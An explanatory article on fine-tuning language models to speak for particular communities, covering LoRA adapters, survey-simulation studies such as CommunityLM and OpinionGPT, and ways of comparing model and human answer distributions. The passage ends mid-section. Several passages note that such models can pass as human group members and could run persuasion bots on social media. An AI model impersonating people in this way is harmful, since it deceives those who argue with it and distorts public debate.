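# Training Language Models to Speak from Particular Viewpoints, and the Risks

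## How a model is trained toward a viewpoint, and how the result is checked

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems train their models on text from a vast number of writers, then train them further to answer in the voice of one helpful assistant. A smaller group of researchers instead trains a model on the writing of one community, demographic group, historical period or person, until it answers questions roughly as the writers would.

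Social scientists hope to test survey questions on such models before they pay human respondents. The method has two risks. A model that writes like a member of a group can pass as one, so people who argue with it may not know it is a machine. A group's text also seldom comes from all its members, so a model may present the views of the few who write most as the views of everyone. How much either risk matters depends on the model's fidelity, meaning how closely its answers match those of the people it represents.

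### Predicting the next word

A token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "Can you come", after which a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a very low one. After "Can you eat", the order reverses. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because each token is drawn at random, the same opening can lead to different continuations, which is useful when a model has to represent people who disagree with each other.

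The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are simply numbers, 175 billion of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Training sets these numbers. A training program runs the model over passages from a corpus (the collection of text used for training), looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and nudges the weights so that this probability rises. In symbols, training searches for the weights θ that minimize the average of

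−log p_θ(u | c)

where c is the context and u the text that followed it in the corpus. The penalty is zero if the model gave the true continuation a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Suppose that "pass the" continues with "salt" 70 times in 100 and with "butter" the other 30. The average penalty is then smallest when the model gives exactly 0.7 and 0.3. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, state the general result: with enough training and enough data, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the corpus. Whether a sentence is true or fair does not enter into the penalty. Only how often such text occurs does.

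Pre-training is the first and by far the largest round of training, and it produces a base model. In a later phase, called post-training, developers adjust the model's weights using dialogues between a user and an assistant until they are satisfied with the assistant's replies. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen corpus. Training a model on one group's text is usually fine-tuning.

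### Why opinions shift along with style

It is easy to see why a model fine-tuned on a group's posts would pick up its slang. That it should also pick up the group's view of taxes, perhaps from posts that hardly mention taxes, needs an explanation. The usual one starts from the fact that a corpus has many authors. Kang and colleagues write the probability of the next utterance u as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

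where z stands for a possible speaker, with that speaker's beliefs, goals and mood. The term p(z | c) is the chance that this kind of speaker is the one talking, given the conversation so far, and p(u | c, z) is the chance that such a speaker would say u. The integral adds up over all possible speakers. No label in the corpus gives z, but a model that picks up clues to it will predict better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* makes the point through a definition: *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and because they persist, inferring them makes the rest of that speaker's text easier to predict. The same holds for a web forum, according to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*: continuing a discussion accurately takes a working model of the participants' goals and dispositions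 as well as their prose.

When the model is then fine-tuned on posts from a single group, it can lower the penalty by favoring that group's vocabulary. It can also do so by raising the probability that the speaker is that kind of person. That second change alters its answers on many subjects at once, including some that the new corpus leaves out. On this account, the model picks up the group's opinions along with its style because both are evidence about z, the kind of person speaking. Marks and colleagues, who develop the idea for AI assistants, are unsure how complete the account is.

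The account requires that wording and opinion go together in ordinary text, and there is decent evidence that they do. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, collected up to 100 recent comments from each of about 2,000 Reddit users, half of them active in a conservative forum and half in a Democratic one. They asked GPT-4o to guess each user's side from comments made in forums on general subjects. Using a user's comments in a single forum, the model scored 0.61 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers pooled only the model's most confident guesses for each user. Comments on religion, economics and health were more revealing than those on sports or fashion, and even words that aren't about politics, such as "Tesla", were linked to users' political leanings.

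But the direction of a shift is hard to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of an open model on 98 examples in which it names a team from a coastal US state as its favorite, and another copy on 99 examples with teams from the American South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The original model put nearly all its probability on a single rating for most questions. Both copies moved well away from it, and in much the same way. Both supported the Second Amendment more than the original did, and both also supported abortion. Terry suggests that the models may only have learned to voice opinions, or may have lost some coherence. A hundred team names are weak evidence about a speaker, so the result does little to undermine the general account. It does show that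 a plausible prediction based on the training data can be wrong, so the model itself has to be measured.

### Adapters, and why they are cheap

In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model may change, so the result is a second model as large as the first. Each version of GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, so it gets expensive to store separate versions for liberal, conservative, German and teenage viewpoints.

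Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way around this, which they named low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix as it is and adds a correction built from two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. Training does not touch it.
- W′ is the matrix that the adapted model in effect uses.
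- B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA therefore has the same shape as W, and one can add the two. Training changes only the numbers in A and B.
- r is the rank, a whole number that the trainer picks, far smaller than d or k.
- α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts. Dividing it by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the trainer tries a different rank.

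Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA starts at zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. Each column of BA is a combination of the r columns of B, so the correction can change the matrix's output in only r independent directions. LoRA therefore works well only if adapting a trained model takes few directions. This was true on the tasks they tested, where they report that a rank of one or two can suffice for GPT-3, even though the full rank is 12,288. But those were tasks like summarizing conversations and turning questions into database queries, so the results don't show whether a group's outlook fits into as few directions.

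A square matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for this total, which is the rank times the sum of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. Full fine-tuning stores the product of those two numbers.

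A trainer can save more space by adapting only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds in GPT-3 at rank 4 and produced a file of 35 megabytes. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions take about 354 gigabytes, nearly all of it the one shared model, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Switching versions means subtracting one BA and adding the next. Each set of small added weights is called a LoRA adapter, and its small size explains how *OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) could offer eleven demographic adapters on top of a single model. It also makes it easier for someone to create a false supporter for each side of an argument.

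### Starting from nothing, or only asking

An adapter is added to a model already trained on the writing of millions of other people. If a current model is fine-tuned this way on letters from the 1850s, its frozen weights still encode the twentieth century. The only sure way to keep such knowledge out is to pre-train a model from random weights, using only the chosen corpus. That corpus then has to supply everything the model learns, including grammar and general knowledge. GPT-3's training text ran to more than 45 terabytes, and no single community has written anything close to that, so a model built this way tends to be small and less fluent.

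At the other extreme, persona prompting leaves the weights unchanged and tells the model in its instructions whom to answer as. It costs almost nothing and needs no access to the weights, so training has to outperform it to be worthwhile. Fine-tuning adds text by members of the group, whereas a persona prompt relies on what the model has already learned about them, much of which outsiders may have written.

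Simulated survey samples go back to a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues in *Political Analysis*. They turned each participant's answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and a few other facts. They then had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability it gave to each candidate. Each backstory yields one simulated respondent, a model that answers a survey in place of a person.

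Argyle and colleagues also took the backstories from a representative survey, because people who write on the internet are not representative of the electorate. If V is the vote and B the backstory, the overall result depends on P(V | B), how people of each kind vote, and on P(B), how common each kind is. GPT-3's training text doesn't reflect the correct P(B), but the survey supplied it, so the researchers needed the model only for P(V | B).

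In 2012, GPT-3 gave a vote for Mitt Romney an average probability of 0.391, while 0.404 of the survey's participants reported voting for him. For Donald Trump, the figures were 0.432 and 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 in 2020, an election held after the model's training text ended. Across participants, the correlation between simulated and reported votes ranged from 0.90 to 0.94. These results made the method famous, but they somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the backstory included party, which nearly determines how a strong partisan votes. Agreement for strong partisans was 97%. Among pure independents, whose votes can't be inferred from party, the correlation in 2020 was 0.02, and the simulated vote matched the reported one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that such voters are hard for anyone to predict. They claimed to reproduce only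 the pattern across a group, not individuals, and warned that models with this kind of fidelity could help someone target groups for manipulation or fraud.

The original GPT-3 was a base model, but most researchers now prompt assistant models. Kang and colleagues think this is a mistake because post-training aims at one consistent voice. They found that base models assigned human replies about the same probability as their own output, while the assistant versions of those models assigned far higher probability to their own output than to anything people had written. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that an assistant model, asked how answers should split between two options, gave 70% to one and 30% to the other, but chose the 70% option every time when asked 200 separate times to pick one.

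The problem persists in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which tests OpenAI's GPT-5.4, still reports meaningful gaps between simulated and human samples. Persona prompts can improve the match, however. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work on a European survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Results also depend on choices that a reader may never notice. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) singles out four: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail and how the answer scales are presented.

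### From a group to a corpus to a model

A corpus used for fine-tuning can misrepresent a group at several points, even though training on the group's own words seems like the more honest method. A misrepresentation at one point carries over into the rest.

Training a model to speak for a group requires deciding who belongs to it. Reddit's forum for old people counts anyone born in or before 1980, so a model trained on it speaks partly for people in their forties. Political groups are no easier to define. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on a forum for American conservatives with survey participants in many countries who placed themselves at 8 or higher on a ten-point scale from left to right. Both definitions are reasonable, but they cover different sets of people.

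Only some members of a group write posts. Reddit's users skew young, as Williams and colleagues note, and most of its discussion is in English wherever the writers live. A survey can weight its participants to bring the sample in line with the population, but a corpus has no such correction. A member who posts ten times a day counts thousands of times as much as one who posts once a year, and a member who only reads does not count at all.

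Then the researcher decides what to keep. Deleting spam is harmless, but filtering by popularity, which is also common, has a drawback. Lee and colleagues kept users whose comments had earned good scores from fellow partisans, and when five human judges read samples of the comments, their majority verdict matched the label for 92% of users. The rule is sensible for labeling, but in a training corpus it would favor members whom the others applaud and exclude, for example, Republicans who annoy other Republicans.

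Finally, the model learns from the text that remains, and every post in it carries several signals at once. A woman's post about her job may also reflect her age and country, and the training objective does not isolate the signal the researcher wants. On topics the corpus doesn't cover, the answers draw on what the original model had already learned. Haller and colleagues acknowledge these limits in their American adapter, whose answers they would rather attribute to "Americans that post on this particular subreddit" than to Americans in general.

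### Style, knowledge and opinion

A model trained on a forum of dairy farmers, for example, might copy their style, including their abbreviations, jokes and typical post length. It might also copy their knowledge, such as what feed costs and which diseases to watch for in spring, or their opinions, such as most members' opposition to certain regulations. In practice, a model can learn some of these without the others. It can sound exactly like a farmer but still give the original assistant's opinions, or it can give the forum's views on subsidies in the style of a press release.

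Evidence that a model's text passes for human is therefore weak evidence that it conveys a particular viewpoint. In a further experiment, Argyle and colleagues had 2,873 people read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by survey participants and some by GPT-3. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. But they guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, so GPT-3's lists conveyed less about the writer's politics.

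Whether a model needs a group's style, knowledge or opinions depends on how it will be used. A model meant to pass as a member of the group in an online argument needs the style and some knowledge, but its opinions can be whatever its operator wants. A model meant to stand in for the group in a survey needs the group's opinions, and its style doesn't matter.

### Comparing a model's answers with people's

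Because members of a group disagree, the model has no single correct answer to give. The target is instead an answer distribution, the share of the group that gives each possible answer to a question. Researchers get the group's distribution from a survey. To get the model's, they either read the probability it assigns to each option or ask it the question many times and count the answers. Williams and colleagues asked each question 500 times.

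The simplest comparison checks whether the model's most common answer is also the group's. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that this test ignores how far the model's answer is from the group's. If most people choose "somewhat likely", a model that favors "very likely" and one that favors "very unlikely" both fail, though the first is much closer. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one answer distribution must shift to become another. If each distribution is a row of sand piles, one per answer, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the number of steps it moves.

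When the answers have a fixed order, a shortcut is to add up the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions. For example, people and a model might answer a question on a four-point scale as follows.

| Answer | People | Model | Running total, people | Running total, model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongly agree | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| 2. Agree | 40% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 30 |
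| 3. Disagree | 30% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| 4. Strongly disagree | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 60 percentage points, or a distance of 0.6 steps. Moving the answers gives the same total: 10% move down from 2 to 1, 30% move up from 2 to 3, and then 20% move up from 3 to 4. Because scales differ in length, Williams and colleagues divide the distance by the largest one possible, which is 3 steps on a four-point scale. The result is 0.2, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

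The model in this example gets the most common answer right and would pass the simple test, but it portrays a group in which nobody feels strongly. This is an example of flattening, which means showing a group as more uniform than it is. Comparing averages would not reliably catch this either. A model that answers 0/40/60/0 has the same average as the people in the table, 2.6, but is still 0.4 steps away. Steps do not apply to questions whose options have no order, such as a choice among parties, so Williams and colleagues use the share of answers that would have to change. With the percentages in the table, that share is 40%.

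A distance is hard to interpret without reference points. Suh and colleagues calculated two for one widely used set of American survey questions. Repeated random samples of the human respondents differ from the full group by 0.031 on average, by chance, so it makes no sense for a model to aim lower. A guess that gives every option the same probability scores 0.178, and a model that scores close to this has learned almost nothing about the group's opinions, however well it writes. Such reference points apply only to the questions and the version of the formula used to calculate them, and distances from different papers are often not comparable.

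The measure scores each question separately, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model has captured how answers to different questions are related. If half of a group supports a higher minimum wage and half supports stricter border controls, for example, a model can match both figures even if its answers don't reflect that hardly anyone in the group supports both. Williams and colleagues therefore also check whether a model's answers to different questions rise and fall together across groups as they do among people. A method that does well on the first test can do badly on this one.

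## Two models trained on Republican and Democratic tweets

In *CommunityLM* (2022), Jiang, Beeferman and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained one copy of a small language model on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats, then checked both against a national election survey. They hoped that people could use such models to explore how the other party sees the world. Their best result, an accuracy of 97.3%, is still cited in new work, but the details they published show that it means less than it seems to.

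### Sorting users by the politicians they follow

Twitter profiles don't list a party, so Jiang and colleagues inferred it from the politicians each user followed. They started with 1,074,650 active accounts in the United States and a list of 457 Republican and 473 Democratic politicians. They classified users as Democrats if they followed at least six of the Democrats and none of the Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two of the Republicans and none of the Democrats. The cutoffs differ because Democrats outnumbered Republicans on Twitter by about 2.65 to 1, according to the Pew Research Center. The rule produced 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, which is close to that ratio.

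Because the rule ignores what people write, a Republican who tweets only about fishing still counts as a Republican. But it drops about three-quarters of the accounts, including everyone who follows politicians from both parties, even if they follow one side only to argue with it. Jiang and colleagues call the remaining users "committed" partisans, which is more accurate than calling them Republicans and Democrats in general. The tweets run from January 2019 to April 10, 2020, the day the survey began, but the lists of followed politicians date from February 2022. If someone switched sides in between, their old tweets are in the new party's corpus.

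After removing very short tweets, the researchers had 4,759,441 from Republicans and 7,554,409 from Democrats. They then randomly sampled the Democratic tweets so that both corpora were the same size.

### From tweets to a prediction

Jiang and colleagues used the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. It was small enough for them to train on a single gaming graphics card, going through each corpus ten times.

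The researchers tested the models against an American National Election Studies survey of 3,080 adults. Participants rated 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as feminists and big business, from 0 (not favorable) to 100 (favorable). For each of the 30 items, the researchers gave both models a short opening, such as "Joe Biden is the", and had each model complete it 1,000 times. A separate program for judging the sentiment of tweets scored each completion as −1, 0 or 1. The researchers predicted that the party whose model had the higher average score for an item would rate that item more warmly in the survey.

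The completions differed as expected. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most probable next word was "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican model's top three were "liar" at 3.0%, "joke" at 2.7% and "hero" at 2.1%.

### How good is 97%?

With the opening "X is the", the two models correctly identified which party felt warmer toward X 97.3% of the time, averaged over five runs. With 30 items, that average and the spread between runs are only possible if the models got 29 right in four runs and all 30 in the fifth. The item they got wrong was "White people".

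| Method | Accuracy | Items correct out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats are warmer" | 70.0% | 21 |
| Original GPT-2, told which party to speak for | 77.3% | 23.2 |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch on the tweets | 90.7% | 27.2 |
| Keyword search of the tweets, using surnames | 93.3% | 28 |
| GPT-3 Curie, told which party to speak for | 93.3% | 28 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the tweets | 97.3% | 29.2 |

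The table gives each method's score with its best wording. The keyword search finds the tweets that mention an item, averages their sentiment for each party and compares the two averages. It missed "illegal immigrants" and "big business", and trails the fine-tuned models by about one item in 30. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model not fine-tuned on these tweets, did equally well when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think".

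Even the one-item lead depends on how the researchers scored the completions. When Jiang and colleagues switched to VADER, a sentiment program based on word lists, the fine-tuned models' score fell to 93.3%, tying with the search. They point out that word lists can't identify "big business is the future" as praise, which is a fair reason to prefer their original program. They also tried four openings on the same 30 items, and the three below the best scored between 84.7% and 96.0%. Without a second set of items, we can't tell how much of the best score came from choosing the opening after seeing the results.

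Training on the tweets did raise accuracy by 20 points, though. The same GPT-2 got only 77.3% when the researchers just told it which party to speak for. Training a separate model for each party also helped. When they fine-tuned a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and named the party in the prompt, accuracy was between 38% and 53%, well below the 70% that always answering "Democrats" would get.

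### Which party, but not by how much

The test measured only whether the models could predict which party felt warmer toward each person or group, so large and small gaps counted equally. Donald Trump's average rating was 77.8 among Republicans and 17.7 among Democrats, a gap of 60 points, while the gap for Asian people was 5.5 points.

In the survey, Democrats gave Fauci an average rating of 66.7 and Republicans 58.3, so it is correct for the Democratic model to favor him more than the Republican model does. But 58.3 is above the middle of the scale, so Republicans also viewed him favorably on average, which a reader would hardly guess from the words "liar" and "joke" at the top of the Republican model's list.

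The models did worse on Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic nomination in 2020. Both rated him highly, which Jiang and colleagues suspect is due to Twitter's unusual mix of users. The keyword search supports this, since it ranked Yang first of the 16 figures in the Democratic tweets and third in the Republican ones. In the survey he came eleventh among Democrats and eighth among Republicans. The models had learned the views in the tweets, which didn't match those of the parties. Yang still counted as a success in the headline test, because Democrats did like him more than Republicans did.

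*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) finds a similar weakness in newer models, which can rank parties' positions but cannot place them on a scale. *Handle with CARE* (2026) compares simulated and real reactions in 207 Reddit communities. Models matched the communities' average attitudes fairly well but lost most of that accuracy on reactions to single posts.

This matters because researchers still recommend CommunityLM. EBanks and Jain (2026), in *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*, propose training such models for individual states, cities or congressional districts. They compare CommunityLM's score of 97.3 with GPT-3's 84.0 on a measure closely related to accuracy, but GPT-3's best score on that measure was 93.5. Smaller areas also provide less text to train on. Only 21 of the 4.76 million Republican tweets contain the phrase "Hispanic people", and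 most congressional districts would presumably have none. *ParliaBench* (2025) suggests that having less text could make the models less consistent. The models it tests, fine-tuned on speeches in the British Parliament, were consistent for the Conservatives and Labour, which supplied 58.9% and 24.3% of the training data, but erratic for smaller parties.

### Copied tweets and individual voices

Jiang and colleagues also checked how many of the generated tweets were new. Of the tweets that began with "X is the", 64.9% from the Republican model and 69.6% from the Democratic model already appeared in the training data. Some overlap is inevitable because many people must have written the same short sentences about politicians. But training for ten passes over the same corpus also encourages memorization, and the researchers advise anyone who wants less repetition to make fewer passes and sample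 words more randomly.

Copying tweets from the training data doesn't make the model's predictions worse, because real tweets are good evidence of what a community thinks. But it does make the model look more like a keyword search, which may be why the model and the keyword search scored so similarly. The main reason to prefer a model is that it can answer questions about subjects its training data rarely mentions, and we can't judge that ability from copied tweets.

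The paper also addresses the ethical objection that asking a model instead of the people themselves risks "erasing individual voices". Jiang and colleagues reply that the model is only an entry point and no substitute for engaging with a community. They add that any automated summary can misread people, and that simpler methods make more mistakes and are therefore "measurably more unfair".

The first reply is sensible if users treat the model that way. The second is weak because it rests on a lead of about one item, and the mistakes counted are wrong guesses about party averages. A method could get every average right and still fail to represent people who disagree with their party. The Republican model did retain some disagreement, since "hero" was among its likeliest words for Fauci, but that disagreement is lost when 1,000 completions are reduced to one number.

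### Sentences about "we" and "they"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 12 models, from GPT-2 to models with 3 billion weights, on the same tweets and found a change that the survey items could not show. They made one pass over the data instead of ten. Before and after training, they had each model complete sentences that began "We are" and "They are", and a sentiment program labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

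The results are in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds that a sentence was positive were 1.86 times as high for "we" as for "they" before fine-tuning, and 4.61 times as high afterward. The odds that a sentence was negative were 1.82 times as high for "they" as for "we" before fine-tuning, and 6.5 times as high afterward. If 10% of a model's "we" sentences were negative, a ratio of 1.82 would mean that about 17% of its "they" sentences were negative, and a ratio of 6.5 would mean about 42%. One negative "they" sentence from the Republican version of GPT-2 reads "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

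Training mostly made the models' output more hostile rather than warmer toward their own side. Both "we" and "they" sentences were positive less often afterward, but the share of positive sentences fell less for "we" sentences, so the ratio between the two grew.

This is an example of amplification, meaning that a trained model leans further to one side than a stated baseline, in this case the same model before training. The ratios do not show whether the models were more hostile than the partisans whose tweets they were trained on.

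To find out which part of the data was responsible for the bias, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the complete corpus and on six versions that left out half or all of the positive sentences about "we", the negative sentences about "they", or both. Removing half made little difference, which is a little surprising because halving the number of hostile sentences should also halve the odds of drawing one. Removing all of one kind reduced the bias more, and removing all of both brought it down to the original model's level or lower.

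Hu and colleagues suggest that showing people fewer such posts might reduce polarization, but an experiment on GPT-2 is weak evidence for how people would respond. The result also complicates building a simulated partisan, because a model trained on the cleaned corpus is more pleasant but no longer talks the way those partisans talk on Twitter.

### Tone is easier to learn than positions

A third study, *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023), used these tweets to examine the emotions in a partisan model's text separately from the positions the text supports. The team fine-tuned one Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to write from either party's perspective. Each training example paired a real tweet with an instruction, such as to give a conservative perspective on some person or subject. They then generated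 1,000 responses per issue and compared them with other collections of tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, and with tweets by members of Congress.

They measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning, separately for liberals and conservatives on each issue. Fine-tuning brought the mix of emotions closer to the real tweets in 20 of 22 comparisons, and the mix of moral language closer in all 22. For stances, meaning whether a text supports or opposes something, it helped in only 15 of 32, and nine of those 15 were about COVID-19. On abortion and the subjects covered by the Congress tweets, the original model was usually closer to what partisans had written. So a model can learn how angry a party sounds about abortion without learning how common each stance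 is among its members.

### News, manifestos and think tanks

Tweets leave out people who read but don't post. One way to include them is to train on what a group reads instead of what it writes. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, using coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and NPR. They trained a separate copy of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on each outlet's articles from the week before a survey. They then compared how much the training had raised the probability of a survey answer, such as "necessary" in a sentence about closing businesses, with the share of that outlet's audience who had chosen it.

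Across questions and outlets, the correlation between the models' scores and the survey answers was 0.458, up from 0.274 for BERT without the news. This still leaves about four-fifths of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Predictions were also better when more of the audience followed the news very closely, which is consistent with the articles contributing to the models' accuracy.

The kind of text affects which opinions change. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports that further training on partisan social media shifted one model's score for social values by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for partisan news. News shifted economic values more than social media did. Even dry prose can cause a shift. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 leaned further left after fine-tuning on just 92 examples from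 left-leaning think tanks.

Party manifestos offer cleaner data than any of these, since a party has agreed on every sentence. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language manifestos. They trained LoRA adapters for two models with a method that makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. For the left-wing adapters, the preferred answers agreed with the left-leaning statements and disagreed with the right-leaning ones, and these preferences were reversed for the right-wing adapters.

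Weeber and colleagues tested the models on statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Although all the training was in English, the models' opinions shifted by about the same amount in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The models started out left-leaning, so training them rightward had a much stronger effect. But when asked to write opinionated summaries instead of agreeing or disagreeing with statements, nearly all the models still leaned left, though those trained on right-wing answers did so the least. A model that gives conservative answers on a questionnaire may therefore still lean slightly left in its writing.

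A model can pick up a viewpoint that nobody intended when its general training data already contains partisan text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models give more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. They link this difference to state-controlled media in the training text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favorable to the government.

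### Partisan text without new training

A large model has read so much political text that it already encodes partisan differences. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in Llama 3.1's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. The pattern separated the two with a score of 0.945, where guessing would give 0.5. Strengthening or removing it as the model wrote changed how partisan the output was, without any fine-tuning.

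Assistant training can hide such differences. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that the same adjustment produced partisan text in a base model and balanced text in its assistant version, even though the internal partisan score changed by the same amount in both. This may help explain why assistants sometimes sound bland when prompted to play a partisan.

Prompting without fine-tuning can also amplify toxicity. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes models that were given samples of real users' tweets in their prompts and replied as those users. Most of the models wrote replies more toxic than the typical tweet in the sample. Training on social media data does not always help, either. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), LoRA adapters trained on such data improved the match with human opinions on average, but had little effect, or a slightly negative one, on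 a model that already performed well.

*Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) reports that a LLaMA-2 model with a LoRA adapter trained on Reddit comments was perceived as more credible than real users. Weeber and colleagues kept their own adapted models private because others could use them to run bots on social media. This precaution is reasonable but limited, because the manifestos and training code are public.

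## Eleven demographic adapters trained on Reddit answers

Haller and colleagues at Humboldt University of Berlin trained OpinionGPT on answers from forums where people answer as members of a stated group. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, had to infer each Twitter user's party from the politicians that user followed. OpinionGPT has models for eleven groups: Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals, conservatives, men, women, teenagers, people over 30 and old people. Visitors to the project's website can type a question and read several groups' answers side by side. Haller's team wanted to make the biases in training text visible instead of suppressing them.

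### Forums where only members answer

Reddit has many forums with names like AskAGerman and AskWomen. Anyone may post a question, but under the rules only Germans, or only women, should answer it. Haller and colleagues found 91 such forums and chose 13. Teenagers and people over 30 each have separate forums for males and females, so the researchers combined the two for each group.

Each training example pairs a post's title, which serves as the question, with one direct reply. The posts date from 2005 to 2022. The goal was 20,000 pairs per group, and eight of the eleven groups reached it. Conservatives supplied 18,000, old people 15,500 and Germans 11,000. The eleven groups together supplied about 204,500 pairs.

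The researchers left out replies that quoted other comments, since these make little sense on their own. They also left out anything longer than 75 words, so that the models would learn to answer briefly. That limit probably removed many of the more carefully qualified replies.

Another filter removed comments by people who had written in several related forums, such as those for liberals and for conservatives. This is sensible because someone who answers as both is breaking the rules of at least one forum. But like the rule that dropped Twitter users who followed politicians from both parties, the filter may also remove people with mixed views.

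### What upvotes select

Reddit users can upvote posts and replies they like. Haller and colleagues took each forum's most upvoted posts and kept the five most upvoted replies to each. In forums too small to supply 20,000 post-reply pairs this way, they used every post with at least one upvote and kept the top three replies. Describing an earlier version of the corpus, they wrote that the relevant forum had "approved of" all the answers.

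The most upvoted opinions may not be typical. Suppose a question gets 20 replies, 12 in favor of some law and 8 against, and 100 readers upvote every reply they agree with. If 60 of the readers favor the law, each reply in favor gets 60 votes and each reply against gets 40. Training data made up of the top five replies would then entirely favor the law, although only 60% of the readers do.

Real votes reflect more than agreement, because people also upvote jokes and useful facts, and early replies have more time to collect votes. Anyone with a Reddit account can vote, whether or not they belong to the group. Still, the filter favors whatever most voters like, and training can't undo this because it pushes a model toward the frequencies in its corpus. A view that many Germans hold but the forum's readers dislike may rarely appear in the German model's answers.

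### From one model to eleven adapters

The first version of OpinionGPT, from September 2023, was a single model. Haller and colleagues fine-tuned all 7 billion weights of Meta's LLaMA on every group's replies together. Each prompt repeated the forum's name three times to indicate which group the model should answer for. They had also tried LoRA adapters but thought full fine-tuning captured the groups better.

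In the version published in 2024, Haller and colleagues reversed that decision and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each group. They built the adapters on Llama 2, a newer model with 13 billion weights, and went through each group's replies three times. They found that the adapters captured each group's views more precisely and that the groups' answers overlapped less.

A plausible reason is that in a single model, every group's replies adjust the same weights, and only the forum's name in the prompt distinguishes the groups. If that name has too little effect on the output, the groups' views blend together. A separate adapter learns from only one group's replies. Similarly, the GPT-2 that Jiang and colleagues trained on both parties' tweets did much worse than their two separate models.

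The direct evidence is thin, though. Haller and colleagues chose between versions by reading answers to questions they had written themselves. They had also switched to a larger model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the adapters.

The results of an automated test differed between the two versions. The models continued openings from Wikipedia articles about people of different races and genders, and a program rated each continuation's attitude toward those people. In the first version, the conservative setting produced the largest share of negative continuations for all five race and gender categories reported. In the later version, the liberal adapter did so for four of the five. Anyone who had used the first version to learn about conservatives would have drawn a conclusion that the later version doesn't support.

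### Eleven answers about gun laws

Haller and colleagues printed every adapter's answer to the question "Do you believe in stricter gun laws?" Eight of them are summarized here.

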